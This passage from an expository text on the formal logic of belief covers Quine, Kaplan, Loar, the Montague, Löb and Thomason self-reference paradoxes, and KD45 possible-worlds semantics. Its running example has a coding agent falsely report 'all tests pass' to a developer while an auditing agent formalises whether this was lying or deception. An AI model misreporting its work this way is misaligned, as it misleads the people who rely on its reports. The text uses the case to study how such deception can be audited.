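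Believes(a, z[¬Compromised(z)], deploy-bot)

So a believes of one account that it is compromised, and believes of the same account that it is not. This does not make a irrational. A contradictory belief would be

Believes(a, z[Compromised(z) ∧ ¬Compromised(z)], deploy-bot)

Quine has no rule for combining the other two formulas into this one, and there should not be one, because the agent came to its two beliefs under different names and has never connected them. It has missed a fact about the company's accounts, but it has not made a logical error.

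The distinction matters for accusations of lying. Suppose a tells p, "svc-114 is clean." The reviewing agent, b, knows that the account has two names and could accuse a of lying, because a called the account clean while believing of that same account that it is compromised. But a was sincere. The belief that makes a statement a lie must therefore be in the two-place form, under the description the speaker used.

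Believing that a claim is false is also easy to confuse with not believing it. The formula with ¬ inside the brackets is true of a. Putting ¬ in front of Believes instead gives "a does not believe of deploy-bot that it is compromised", which is false.

### The shortest spy

In 1956 Quine thought that exportation was valid in general, but Kaplan's *Quantifying In* (1968) showed that it is not. Suppose Ralph believes that there are spies and that no two are the same height. He concludes that one of them is the shortest, and so believes that the shortest spy is a spy. If there is in fact a shortest spy, exportation gives "Ralph believes of the shortest spy that he is a spy". It follows that there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy, even though Ralph doesn't suspect anybody.

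The same argument invalidates our success on test 5. Suppose every account has its own number, and let k be short for "the compromised account with the lowest number".

1. a believes that some account is compromised: Believes(a, [∃x Compromised(x)]).
2. a knows that the accounts have different numbers, and works out that k is compromised: Believes(a, [Compromised(k)]).
3. By exportation, Believes(a, z[Compromised(z)], k).
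4. If some account really is compromised, k is an account, so ∃x Believes(a, z[Compromised(z)], x).

Any agent capable of the reasoning in step 2 now counts as suspecting a particular account.

According to *A notorious affair called exportation* (Burdick, 1991), Jaakko Hintikka persuaded Quine to give up the rule with an argument of this kind, which Robert Sleigh also pressed. Quine later allowed a restricted version, described in *Relational Belief* (Salmon, 1995), which adds the premise that there is something the believer takes to be the shortest spy. He also suggested requiring that the believer know who the shortest spy is.

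Other philosophers keep exportation without restriction. They say it is true, but misleading in conversation, that Ralph believes of the shortest spy that he is a spy. Saul Kripke replied with a stranger case, which Tayebi (2019) discusses in *Against Kripke on Unrestricted Exportation*. In a version of it for the running case, the developer p has been misled into believing σ, "all tests pass", and also believes that deploy-bot is compromised. Given these beliefs, p will agree that "the thing that is deploy-bot if all tests pass, and the office printer if they don't" is compromised. But the tests failed, so this description refers to the printer. Exportation then implies that p believes of the printer that it is compromised.

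Tayebi defends exportation by distinguishing two ways of using a description. If p uses this description merely to pick out deploy-bot, we should export a belief about deploy-bot. If the description means "whatever fits", p doesn't have the original belief. I think this is reasonable for English, but it helps less in a formal language, where a description normally means "whatever fits". In many logics of belief, agents also believe everything that follows from their beliefs. "The thing that fits is compromised" follows from p's two beliefs, so p would believe it, and we would export a belief about the printer.

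### Kaplan's conditions on names

Kaplan's solution is to define belief about a thing in terms of belief under a name, where names include descriptions. As a first attempt, a believes of deploy-bot that it is compromised if some name α (alpha) denotes deploy-bot and a believes the sentence "α is compromised". Under this definition, a's belief that the account is compromised doesn't contradict its belief that the account isn't, because the two beliefs use different names for the account.

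But "the shortest spy" denotes the shortest spy, so the definition makes exportation valid. Kaplan therefore replaces denoting with a more demanding relation, R:

∃α (R(α, deploy-bot, a) ∧ a believes "α is compromised")

R(α, x, a), "α represents x to a", requires three things:

- α denotes x.
- α is a name *of* x for a, which means that x played a significant part in how a acquired the name.
- α is sufficiently vivid for a.

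Kaplan explains the difference between denoting and being *of* something by comparing names with pictures. A photograph of one twin may look just as much like the other, but it is a photograph of the one who stood in front of the camera. Denoting, like resemblance, depends on content, while being *of* something depends on causal history. Vividness depends only on how rich the believer's conception is, so even a completely imaginary character can be vivid.

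"The shortest spy" fails the causal condition because that spy had nothing to do with how Ralph arrived at the description. But the causal condition isn't always enough. When Sherlock Holmes examines a victim, "the murderer" denotes the murderer and is causally connected to him, yet that alone does not give Holmes a suspect. Kaplan uses the vividness condition to deal with such cases.

The agent in test 5 may be more like Holmes than Ralph. If the intruder's use of the stolen password set off the alert, the description "the account the intruder got into" has the right causal history, and only its lack of vividness prevents us from concluding that a suspects a particular account.

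That relies heavily on vividness, which Kaplan admits is a matter of degree and partly relative to our interests. He does not require the believer to be able to recognise or locate the thing, so an agent could have a detailed profile of an account's behaviour, vivid by any normal standard, and still be unable to pick the account out of a list of forty. Someone writing audit rules would do better to replace vividness with a condition they can check, such as whether a can supply an identifier that the lock command accepts. This condition differs from Kaplan's, but it would answer p's question.

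### Crawford's defence of Quine

In *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes: Quine Revisited*, Crawford (2008) argues that Kaplan is solving the wrong problem. Quine's original contrast was between attitudes that relate someone to a particular thing and attitudes that don't. Whether the person knows which thing it is, in any useful sense, is a separate question. Suppose a circus hires Ernest to recover its escaped lions. He is hunting those particular lions, although he may never have seen them and may be unable to recognise them.

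Similarly, p might ask a to find the account that deployed Friday's release. There is a particular account that a is looking for, even though a does not know which one it is.

On this view a belief involving a description relates the believer to whatever the description picks out. The conclusion of the shortest-spy argument is then true but says little. Only the talk of spies, Crawford suggests, makes us read it as something that would interest the FBI. If we want the stronger claim, we can add a further condition:

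∃x (Believes(a, z[Compromised(z)], x) ∧ Identifies(a, x))

I find this a better way to write audit rules than building the condition into "believes of", because it makes the standard of identification explicit. But test 5, as originally stated, then fails for any agent that thinks of a suitable description. To keep the test, we would have to apply it to the stronger formula.

Crawford finds a real problem in Quine's account. Quine holds that the two-place report "Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy" is not about Ortcutt, because the name appears only inside the brackets. But whether that belief is true depends on Ortcutt. It is also hard to see how exportation could turn a report that isn't about Ortcutt into one that is.

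The repair comes from Brian Loar, who in 1972 proposed using the name twice:

Believes(a, z[z = deploy-bot ∧ Compromised(z)], deploy-bot)

The name outside the brackets identifies the account, so we can replace it with another name for the same account. We can't replace the name inside, because it shows how a thinks of the account. If we drop the first half of the attribute, we get "a believes of deploy-bot that it is compromised". This step doesn't need exportation, because the name was outside the brackets from the start.

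Loar's form also answers another of Kaplan's objections. Suppose new evidence makes a unsure about svc-114, while it still believes that deploy-bot is compromised. We might try to write that a does not believe of the account that it is compromised, but that is false, because a does believe this of the account under its other name. Kaplan can express a's doubt, because his formulas mention names. With Loar's form, Crawford can do so too:

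¬Believes(a, z[z = svc-114 ∧ Compromised(z)], deploy-bot)

¬Believes(a, z[z = svc-114 ∧ ¬Compromised(z)], deploy-bot)

Both can be true while a still believes that deploy-bot is compromised. (We should add that a does believe of the account that it is svc-114. Otherwise the two formulas would also be true of an agent that had never heard of it.)

Loar's form needs a real object outside the brackets. If agent a invents an account called "admin-7" and believes that the account is compromised, no such object exists, and we have to go back to the two-place form. Crawford leaves such cases for later, but anyone describing language models will meet them often.

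Quine's account is also hard to apply to a suspected liar. Crawford shows that it assumes people who understand a sentence believe what it expresses exactly when they believe the sentence to be true. In Quine's story, we learn what Ralph believes from what he sincerely affirms and denies. But b can't assume that a is sincere when investigating a, so b needs other evidence, such as which accounts a locks.

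### Comparisons, nested beliefs and equivalent contents

Taking names out of the brackets can change what a report means. In an example that Salmon takes from Kaplan, Ralph thinks that his brown-hatted suspect is taller than the respectable citizen. If we turn this into a three-place belief about Ortcutt, we get Believes(Ralph, z[z is taller than z], Ortcutt), according to which Ralph thinks that Ortcutt is taller than himself. The remedy is to use four places and name Ortcutt twice:

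Believes(Ralph, yz[y is taller than z], Ortcutt, Ortcutt)

An agent that believes deploy-bot has more permissions than svc-114 needs the same treatment.

Nested beliefs are harder to fix, and b's verdict on a is full of them. Salmon gives Ralph a friend, Kevin, who knows that the two men are one. In the running case b can play Kevin's part. Knowing that the account has two names, b correctly believes that a does not believe that svc-114 is compromised. Salmon argues that b therefore believes of the account that a does not believe that it is compromised. But Quine's rules keep an outside variable from entering the inner brackets, so the nearest formula is

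Believes(b, z[¬Believes(a, y[Compromised(y)], z)], svc-114)

This means that b takes the account to be one that a doesn't suspect under any name. But b knows that a suspects it under the name "deploy-bot", so a true report has become a false formula. The safe course is to leave b's belief in the two-place form, with the name that a would use:

Believes(b, [¬Believes(a, [Compromised(svc-114)])])

Salmon would rather drop Quine's ban on quantifying in. Following Bertrand Russell, he allows propositions that contain Ortcutt himself instead of a description of him, so Ralph can believe something about Ortcutt that isn't tied to any particular name. This account fails test 4, at least for proper names. Salmon accepts this, and holds that Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy no matter how sincerely he denies it.

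Quine's notation also has trouble with test 6. The name of a proposition is itself in an extensional place, so we can swap two names for the same proposition. When Quine was writing, the usual view was that two bracketed sentences name the same proposition when the sentences are logically equivalent. On that view, σ and "σ, and either the licence server is running or it is not" give us the same proposition, and a cannot believe one without believing the other.

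Sets are clearer than intensions but too coarse to be the objects of attitudes. Nobody finds a unicorn or a griffin, so the set of unicorn-finders is the same as the set of griffin-finders, since both are empty. If hunting were a relation to such a set, anyone hunting unicorns would also be hunting griffins. Quine called intensions "creatures of darkness" and preferred to replace them with quoted sentences, so that Ralph "believes-true" the sentence "Ortcutt is a spy".

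## Naming the believed sentence as an object

The last section's brackets named contents without settling what a content is. Quine's preferred answer was a sentence. Instead of "a believes that all tests pass" we write

Believes(a, "σ")

where "σ" is the name of a string of symbols. Strings join agents, principals and reports in the domain, and Believes holds or fails to hold of pairs, as any two-place predicate does. First-order logic needs no changes.

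### Quoted sentences

This approach passes tests 4 and 6 because sentences with different spellings are different objects. "Compromised(deploy-bot)" and "Compromised(svc-114)" refer to the same account but are different strings, so agent a can believe one and not the other (test 4). The same is true of σ and "σ, and either the licence server is running or it is not" (test 6). The approach passes test 3 for the same reason as the brackets do, and test 7 because no axiom leads from an intended outcome to a foreseen one.

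As with the brackets, a quantifier outside the quotation marks cannot bind an x inside them. *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* therefore again uses a three-place form, "a believes 'Compromised(y)' satisfied by x", in which the account x is a separate argument. This form passes test 5 as long as we do not allow unrestricted exportation.

Since contents are now in the domain, we can also quantify over them. With SaysTo(a, p, s) for "a says the sentence s to p", an auditor can ask whether a has told p anything that it does not believe:

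∃s (SaysTo(a, p, s) ∧ ¬Believes(a, s))

Test 2 no longer needs a separate axiom for each sentence, because one axiom covers them all:

∀x ∀y ∀z ∀s (Deceives(x, y, z, s) → (Believes(y, s) ∧ ¬True(s)))

The predicate True must be restricted, however, because Alfred Tarski proved that a reasonably expressive language cannot consistently contain a predicate for which True("φ") ↔ φ holds for every sentence φ of that language.

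Quotation also ties belief to a language, because the same string can mean different things in different languages. For example, "0" reports success in a Unix shell but stands for "false" in Python. Quine's full form is therefore "a believes-true S in L". The believer need not speak L. We can say that a mouse afraid of a cat fears-true an English sentence, which Quine compares to calling a prehistoric ocean current clockwise, though clocks did not yet exist.

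The logician Alonzo Church objected that such a report changes the subject. Take these two sentences:

- a believes that all tests pass.
- a believes the proposition that "all tests pass" means in English.

If an English sentence reports a's belief in a that-clause, its German translation tells a German reader what a believes. If the sentence quotes the belief instead, the translation leaves the quoted words in English, so a reader who knows no English learns only that a believes whatever those words mean. If translation preserves meaning, the two English sentences differ in meaning.

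Quine replied that the same argument would separate "there are unicorns" from "'There are unicorns' is true in English". Tarski's account of truth requires only that these two sentences agree in truth value, not that they mean the same, and Quine required no more for belief. That is enough for an audit, where the question is whether a report about agent a is true. Quine was more troubled by having to bring in languages at all, since it is unclear what counts as one language and what counts as two.

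Distinguishing beliefs by spelling can also produce too many beliefs. "Lawyers are wealthy" and "attorneys are wealthy" are different strings, but few people would count them as two beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church*, Church used his translation argument again in 1954 on a puzzle of this kind from Benson Mates. In Seymour's (1992) *A Sentential Theory for Propositional Attitudes*, Pierre believes that London is pretty if he believes some sentence that translates to "London is pretty". This handles the case where Pierre's sentence is in French, but the results of tests 4 and 6 then depend on how strict a translation has to be.

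Quotation is the natural choice for "says" when the agent is a language model, because its outputs are already sentences. Agent b can copy the quoted sentence in SaysTo(a, p, "all tests pass") from the message log. There is no comparable record for "believes". If a reruns one failing test before writing its report, it may well believe that the test is important, though the sentence "this test is important" appears nowhere in the session. The sentence in Believes(a, "σ") is then b's label for a's state, and b has to justify choosing it.

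### Concepts and propositions

In *First Order Theories of Individual Concepts and Propositions*, McCarthy (1979) wanted a program to be able to work out who knows a telephone number before trying to call someone. Suppose Mike and Mary have the same number. If Pat dialled Mike's number, Pat also dialled Mary's, but Pat can know Mike's number without knowing Mary's.

Following Gottlob Frege, McCarthy takes "Mike's telephone number" to stand for a number when we talk about dialling it, and for a *concept* of the number when we talk about knowing it. He gives each its own term. With capitals for concepts, we have

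telephone(mike) = telephone(mary)

TELEPHONE(MIKE) ≠ TELEPHONE(MARY)

A function, denot, leads from each concept to the thing it is a concept of, so both of these concepts have the same denotation. Pat's knowledge is a relation to the concept:

Knows(pat, TELEPHONE(MIKE))

We can still swap equals for equals everywhere, but this doesn't let us conclude that Pat knows Mary's number, because the two concepts are not equal. To conclude that, we would also need the premise that Pat knows the numbers are the same, along with axioms about knowledge.

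The compromised account gets the same treatment. DEPLOY-BOT and SVC-114 are two concepts of one account, and a can believe COMPROMISED(DEPLOY-BOT) without believing COMPROMISED(SVC-114), so test 4 comes out right. (McCarthy separates Ralph's two beliefs about Ortcutt in this way.)

For test 5 we have to decide which concepts count, or "the compromised account with the lowest number" will cause trouble again. McCarthy uses *standard* concepts. Pat knows Mike's number if there is some number n such that Pat knows that Mike's number equals the standard concept of n, which for a telephone number means its digits:

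∃n Knows(pat, EQUAL(TELEPHONE(MIKE), STANDARD(n)))

An account's standard concept could be the identifier that the lock command accepts. McCarthy says the idea is clear for integers but admits it is not obvious how to handle knowing a person.

Whether concepts pass test 6 depends on when two concepts count as the same. McCarthy leaves open whether NOT(NOT(Q)) is the concept Q or a different concept with the same truth value. Any rule will do if it never counts a true concept and a false one as the same. If all logically equivalent concepts count as the same, concepts fail the test, and with quantifiers there is also no general procedure for deciding whether two expressions stand for the same concept. If logically equivalent concepts are all kept distinct, concepts pass the test, but they are then hard to distinguish from sentences in an abstract language that has a grammar but no fixed spelling.

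Propositions are the coarse option, because logically equivalent sentences all express the same proposition. They don't depend on a language, so someone who believes "Londres est jolie" and someone who believes "London is pretty" can believe the same thing. They pass test 4, because it is not a truth of logic that deploy-bot is svc-114. They fail test 6 by design. Quine also found a technical fault in treating logically equivalent contents as the same. Assuming the logic of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, he proved that if logically equivalent attributes are identical, then so are any attributes that apply to the same things.

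| Object of belief | Test 4: two names | Test 5: which account | Test 6: equivalent contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | passes | passes with a separate place for the account | passes |
| Concept | passes | passes if only standard concepts count | depends on when concepts are the same |
| Proposition | passes | passes with a separate place for the account | fails |

On these tests sentences do best. Unfortunately, they also make it easy to write down axioms that contradict each other.

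### A sentence about itself

Once sentences are things with names, some of them are about themselves. English can manage this without the words "this sentence". Take the phrase "is unknown to a when it follows its own quotation" and put it after its own quotation:

"is unknown to a when it follows its own quotation" is unknown to a when it follows its own quotation.

The sentence that a supposedly does not know is this very sentence.

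The formal version uses a function d. (Nested quotation marks soon become unreadable, so from here on ⌜φ⌝ is the name of φ.) Given the name of a formula with the variable y in it, d returns the name of the sentence we get by replacing y with the name of that formula. Now let

R(y) be ¬Knows(a, d(y))

κ be R(⌜R(y)⌝)

Written out, κ (kappa) is ¬Knows(a, d(⌜R(y)⌝)). But d(⌜R(y)⌝) is the name of the sentence we get by putting ⌜R(y)⌝ for y in R(y), and that sentence is κ. Hence

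κ ↔ ¬Knows(a, ⌜κ⌝)

Logicians call κ a diagonal sentence. It is true exactly when a does not know it.

The construction is simple because d only finds a symbol and replaces it. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that elementary arithmetic can define d if sentences have code numbers. In *Languages with Self-Reference II*, Perlis (1988) argues that any language for commonsense reasoning needs to be able to represent such replacements. For example, if agent a cannot represent changing one word of a sentence, it cannot understand the question of why it wrote "all tests pass" instead of "most tests pass".

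### Montague's contradiction

In 1963 the logician Richard Montague showed that two plausible principles about knowledge contradict each other in such a language:

- Truth: Knows(a, ⌜φ⌝) → φ, for every sentence φ.
- Knowledge of theorems: if we can prove φ, we can prove Knows(a, ⌜φ⌝).

The first has to hold if "knows" means knows. The second is an idealisation, on which a knows everything that the theory proves. With κ, the contradiction takes only a few lines:

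1. κ ↔ ¬Knows(a, ⌜κ⌝), by the construction of κ.
2. Knows(a, ⌜κ⌝) → κ, by Truth.
3. Knows(a, ⌜κ⌝) → ¬Knows(a, ⌜κ⌝), from 1 and 2.
4. ¬Knows(a, ⌜κ⌝), from 3, since knowing κ would imply not knowing it.
5. κ, from 1 and 4.
6. Knows(a, ⌜κ⌝), from 5 by knowledge of theorems.

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so an audit system with these axioms could prove both that *a* deceived *p* and that *a* did not.

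### Löb's theorem and Thomason's result

It may seem that belief is safe, since beliefs can be false and nobody wants the Truth principle for them. But three principles about belief cause trouble without it. Writing B⌜φ⌝ for Believes(a, ⌜φ⌝), they are:

- Belief in theorems: if we can prove φ, we can prove B⌜φ⌝.
- Closure: B⌜φ → ψ⌝ → (B⌜φ⌝ → B⌜ψ⌝).
- Positive introspection: B⌜φ⌝ → B⌜B⌜φ⌝⌝. If a believes φ, it believes that it does.

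Provability in arithmetic satisfies all three conditions. In 1955, Martin Löb proved a theorem about provability that also holds for any other predicate B that satisfies them. If we can prove B⌜φ⌝ → φ for some sentence φ, we can prove φ itself. The proof uses a diagonal sentence λ (lambda), built so that λ ↔ (B⌜λ⌝ → φ).

1. λ → (B⌜λ⌝ → φ), by the construction of λ.
2. B⌜λ⌝ → B⌜B⌜λ⌝ → φ⌝, from 1 by belief in theorems and closure.
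3. B⌜λ⌝ → (B⌜B⌜λ⌝⌝ → B⌜φ⌝), from 2 by closure.
4. B⌜λ⌝ → B⌜B⌜λ⌝⌝, by positive introspection.
5. B⌜λ⌝ → B⌜φ⌝, from 3 and 4.
6. B⌜φ⌝ → φ, which we assumed we could prove.
7. B⌜λ⌝ → φ, from 5 and 6.
8. λ, from 7 and the construction of λ.
9. B⌜λ⌝, from 8 by belief in theorems.
10. φ, from 7 and 9.

If we add a fourth principle, that a's beliefs are consistent, the theory becomes inconsistent. Let ⊥ be a contradiction such as σ ∧ ¬σ. The new principle is ¬B⌜⊥⌝, which is equivalent to B⌜⊥⌝ → ⊥ because ⊥ is never true. This has the form that Löb's theorem requires, with ⊥ as φ, so we can prove ⊥.

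In 1980, Richmond Thomason published a related result about an agent a who believes a suitable theory of arithmetic and all logical truths, and whose beliefs satisfy closure and positive introspection. If a also believes "if I believe φ, then φ" for every φ, then a believes every sentence. People often describe this result as a proof that belief as a predicate is inconsistent, which is slightly different from what Thomason proved. His proof uses a diagonal sentence μ for which arithmetic proves μ ↔ ¬B⌜μ⌝.

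1. B⌜μ ↔ ¬B⌜μ⌝⌝, because a believes arithmetic.
2. B⌜B⌜μ⌝ → μ⌝, because a believes itself reliable.
3. B⌜μ⌝, by closure, since μ follows from the two sentences that a believes in 1 and 2.
4. B⌜B⌜μ⌝⌝, from 3 by positive introspection.
5. B⌜¬B⌜μ⌝⌝, from 1 and 3 by closure.

By 4 and 5, a has contradictory beliefs, so by closure it believes every sentence. Thomason's premises are still consistent, since they are all true in a model where a believes every sentence. They become inconsistent if we add that a does not believe contradictions, which is how Bolander states the result in *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge*.

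The second premise is more reasonable than it looks, since a careful agent might well accept "if I believe that the tests pass, they pass" for each report it is willing to sign. Thomason's result shows that, given the other premises, the agent cannot accept such a conditional for every sentence.

### Why operators seem safer

All these principles about belief hold without contradiction in KD45, the standard logic of belief. KD45 treats belief as an operator, which attaches to a formula, as in B_a σ, rather than to the formula's name. The usual operator language has no variables for sentences and no function like d, so one cannot construct κ, λ or μ in it.

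Perlis shows that this safety comes from limits on what the language can express. He starts with an operator logic of knowledge and adds names for sentences, a substitution function and a truth predicate restricted so that it is consistent on its own. The combination is inconsistent because "a knows that s is true", where s is a variable, acts as a knowledge predicate. The rest of the proof is much like Montague's.

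Even with an operator, we still face the choice if we also want to quantify over what a said or believes. To formalize "a told p something it does not believe", we need a variable for the thing told. If we get that variable by adding a truth predicate to an operator logic, we have to restrict the axioms just as we would for a predicate.

### Ways out and what they cost

**Typed languages.** Tarski avoided the paradoxes of truth with a hierarchy of languages, in which each truth predicate applies only to sentences from lower levels. The same approach works for belief. If σ is at level 0, "p believes σ" is at level 1, "a intends p to believe σ" is at level 2, and "b believes that a intends p to believe σ" is at level 3. This rules out the diagonal sentences, because no predicate can apply to a sentence at its own level.

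Seymour argues that we need levels anyway. On his account, a general statement about beliefs gets its truth conditions from the sentences that can replace its variable. If the statement were itself one of those sentences, it would need truth conditions before it could get them.

The drawback is that a claim about everything an agent writes must have a higher level than the sentences it covers. Suppose a writes, "p believes nothing that b writes", and b writes, "p believes nothing that a writes". Each sentence covers the other, so each must have a higher level than the other, which is impossible. Kripke made this point about truth in 1975. Two people can each make claims about everything the other says without knowing the levels of the other's statements.

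**Restricting the axioms.** Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque showed in 1986 that we can keep one language and apply the axioms only to some of its sentences. As Bolander explains, these are the "regular" sentences, in which Believes applies to the name of a particular regular formula and never to a bare variable. Regular sentences can still express nested beliefs and many general claims, such as that one agent believes another to be right about the departure time of every train. Montague's principles are consistent over regular sentences, and so are Thomason's with consistency added. Removing a layer of quotation from a regular sentence always leaves fewer layers, so the process eventually ends, which it never would for κ.

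One of Bolander's examples of an excluded sentence is a user's belief that the system only utters what it believes. In the running case, that is p's trust in a:

Believes(p, ⌜∀s (SaysTo(a, p, s) → Believes(a, s))⌝)

We can still write this formula, but closure does not apply to it, so p's trust and p's belief that a said σ do not let us derive that p believes that a believes σ. This is a serious loss because a liar usually depends on the hearer making that inference.

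Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus recovered much of it in 1998. They allow variables for sentences if the quantifier is limited to a designated class, which in Bolander's proof contains only the regular sentences. So p can trust a about every regular sentence, including σ, but not about a's general claim "I only tell you what I believe", which is not regular. This seems the best of the restrictions for auditing deception, since the sentences it excludes are rarely in dispute.

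**Weaker axioms.** We can also give up one of the principles. Perlis keeps the principle that the agent believes every theorem, and defines knowledge as true belief, using a restricted truth predicate. The agent still knows ordinary logical truths, such as that the cat either is or is not on the mat. But for a diagonal sentence, which refers to itself, the theory no longer guarantees that the agent knows "this sentence is true or it isn't".

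In Perlis's theory, an agent believes whatever can be proved from a fixed list of axioms, so the definition is out of date as soon as the agent learns something. Perlis also shows how beliefs about one's own beliefs can fail. If an agent has exactly two beliefs, A and B, and comes to believe that it has exactly two beliefs, it then has three, and the new one is false.

For a coding agent, belief in theorems and closure are the obvious principles to drop, since no real system believes everything that follows from its beliefs. The accusation against a requires only that p believes σ and a believes ¬σ, plus whatever reasoning steps b can show that p and a took, so it doesn't need either principle in full generality.

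If an agent does not believe all the consequences of its beliefs, we need to say which ones it does believe. Konolige's deduction model (*A Deduction Model of Belief and Its Logics*, 1984) represents an agent by an initial set of sentences in an internal language and a process for deriving some of their consequences. The agent believes a sentence exactly when this process derives it.

Suppose a's initial set contains these two sentences:

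Test(t)

¬Passed(t)

Together they imply that σ is false, since t is a test that did not pass. But if a's only rule of inference is to go from φ and φ → ψ to ψ, it cannot get from one failed test to "not all tests pass". So a does not believe ¬σ, and telling p that all tests pass would not be a lie, even though a's context contained proof that σ is false. If a can also infer the denial of a general claim from a counterexample, then it does believe ¬σ.

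The model therefore passes test 6 for agents whose rules are too weak to satisfy the principles behind Löb's and Thomason's results, since those derivations depend on the principles. In Konolige's early work, as Perlis describes it, an agent can reason about what another agent can prove but not about what it can prove itself, which removes another source of diagonal sentences.

Seymour distinguishes a "material" sense of belief, in which people believe whatever their beliefs imply, from an "intentional" sense, in which they believe what they are disposed to assent to. In the material sense, a did believe that σ was false, so not everyone would clear it of lying. But lying requires belief in the intentional sense, because an agent that never noticed the conflict was careless rather than insincere.

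To apply Konolige's model, b has to know a's initial sentences and rules. If a is a program that stores facts in a database and applies listed rules to them, b can read both. A language model has no such list, and what it concludes from a test log can change with the prompt or with how long it reasons. b can instead give the same model the same log in several fresh sessions and see whether it concludes that σ is false. If it does so every time, b has some evidence that a drew the conclusion too, but b is still inferring what a believed from what other sessions wrote.

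## Writing belief as an operator over possible worlds

In 1962 the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka described an agent's beliefs in terms of the situations consistent with them, rather than as a list of stored sentences. The lecture slides *Logical Foundations* explain the idea with a poker player who holds the ace of spades. She considers every possible deal and rules out those in which somebody else has that card. She believes whatever is true in all the remaining deals.

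Logicians call these situations possible worlds. A world settles the truth of every sentence, including sentences about what agents believe. Each agent a has a relation R_a between worlds, where R_a(x, y) means that at world x, a's beliefs leave world y open. The operator B_a, "a believes that", then has this truth clause:

B_a φ is true at x exactly when φ is true at every world y such that R_a(x, y).

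A possible-worlds model consists of the worlds, the relations and the facts at each world.

### The running case in three worlds

Suppose b has compared r with the test log but does not yet know whether p believed the report. Three worlds are enough to describe this:

- w1 is the actual world. The tests failed, and p believes the report.
- w2 is the world as p takes it to be. All the tests passed, and everyone believes so.
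- w3 is like w1, except that p has opened the log and believes that the tests failed. Agent a has not noticed and still thinks that p believes the report.

| World | σ | Open to a | Open to p | Open to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | false | w1 | w2 | w1, w3 |
| w2 | true | w2 | w2 | w2 |
| w3 | false | w1 | w3 | w1, w3 |

The test results are the same in w1 and w3, but these are different worlds because p's beliefs differ. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) has a model with a similar pair. Bob is late for a meeting in both worlds, but Alice knows it in only one.

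We evaluate formulas from the inside out. To evaluate B_a ¬σ at w1, we check ¬σ in every world a considers possible there. The only one is w1, where σ is false, so B_a ¬σ is true. For B_p σ at w1, the only world to check is w2, where σ is true, so B_p σ is true. Since σ is false at w1, p's belief is false there, which gives us the counterexample we need for test 3.

B_b B_a ¬σ is true at w1 because B_a ¬σ is true at both w1 and w3. But b has no opinion on whether the report fooled p. B_b B_p σ is false because p does not believe σ at w3, and B_b ¬B_p σ is false because p does believe it at w1.

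| Formula | w1 | w2 | w3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B_a ¬σ (a believes σ is false) | true | false | true |
| B_p σ (p believes σ) | true | true | false |
| B_b B_a ¬σ (b believes that a believes σ is false) | true | false | true |
| B_b B_p σ (b believes that p believes σ) | false | true | false |
| B_a B_p σ (a believes that p believes σ) | true | true | true |
| B_p B_a σ (p believes that a believes σ) | true | true | false |

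At this point b can sincerely accuse a of saying something that a believed was false, but not of deceiving p. If b learned that p had believed the report, b's column would no longer include w3.

A program can do the same calculation by labelling each world with the subformulas that are true there, starting with the shortest. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues show that the time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the formula and the model, but they warn that models can be very large. If thirty tests can each pass or fail independently, there are more than a billion worlds.

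### The KD45 axioms

KD45 takes its name from four axioms. Each of the last three matches a condition on R_a.

| Axiom | Formula | Condition on R_a |
|---|---|---|
| K | B_a(φ → ψ) → (B_a φ → B_a ψ) | none |
| D | B_a φ → ¬B_a ¬φ | serial: ∀x ∃y R_a(x, y) |
| 4 | B_a φ → B_a B_a φ | transitive: ∀x ∀y ∀z ((R_a(x, y) ∧ R_a(y, z)) → R_a(x, z)) |
| 5 | ¬B_a φ → B_a ¬B_a φ | Euclidean: ∀x ∀y ∀z ((R_a(x, y) ∧ R_a(x, z)) → R_a(y, z)) |

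There is also a rule that if φ is valid, so is B_a φ.

Axiom D rules out contradictory beliefs. It corresponds to a serial relation, under which at least one world is always open to a. If no world were open to a, B_a φ would be true for every φ, just as "all tests pass" is true when there are no tests.

Axiom 4, positive introspection, matches transitivity. Suppose B_a φ is true at x, y is open from x, and z is open from y. By transitivity, z is open from x, so φ is true at z. This holds for every z open from y, so B_a φ is true at every y open from x, and therefore B_a B_a φ is true at x. If the relation is not transitive, there are x, y and z such that y is open from x and z is open from y, but z is not open from x. If φ is true everywhere except at z, then B_a φ is true at x and false at y, so axiom 4 fails at x.

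Axiom 5 covers the beliefs that a lacks. If a does not believe φ at x, then φ is false at some world y open from x. By the Euclidean condition, y is also open from every world open from x, so a does not believe φ at any of those worlds.

Together, the last two conditions mean that if agent a leaves world v open at world w, the same worlds are open to a at v as at w. This is easy to check in the first table, because whenever an agent's entry at one world lists another world, the agent's entries at both worlds must be the same. For example, b's entry at w1 lists w1 and w3, and so does b's entry at w3.

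KD45 omits axiom T, B_a φ → φ, which belongs in logics of knowledge and holds when every world is accessible from itself. If we define knowledge as true belief, p does not know σ at w1, because σ is false there. But at w2, the only world accessible to p, σ is true and p believes it, so p knows σ. At w1, p therefore believes that it knows σ. So a deceived principal cannot discover the deception by introspection alone, even if its introspection is perfect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Aspects of Multi-Modal Logic* has another three-world model in which an agent does not know something and does not know that it doesn't.

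Axioms K and D are commonly accepted for belief, but 4 and 5 are disputed. *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (Lorini, 2018) reports that Hintikka accepted 4 for belief but rejected 5, and that some later logicians have argued against both. We did not need 4 or 5 to evaluate any formula in the running case.

### Translating belief into first-order logic

The truth clause for B_a already contains a quantifier, "every world y". We can write it out if we give each sentence letter a place for a world. Let S(x) mean that σ is true at x. The standard translation then turns "B_a φ at x" into

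∀y (R_a(x, y) → φ at y)

Applying it twice, we get this translation of B_b B_a ¬σ at w1:

∀y (R_b(w1, y) → ∀z (R_a(y, z) → ¬S(z)))

The conditions in the KD45 table are first-order sentences too, so we can add them as premises and give the whole problem to an ordinary theorem prover. Robert Moore used this approach for knowledge in 1977. *Logical Foundations* criticises the results as slow to prove and hard to read.

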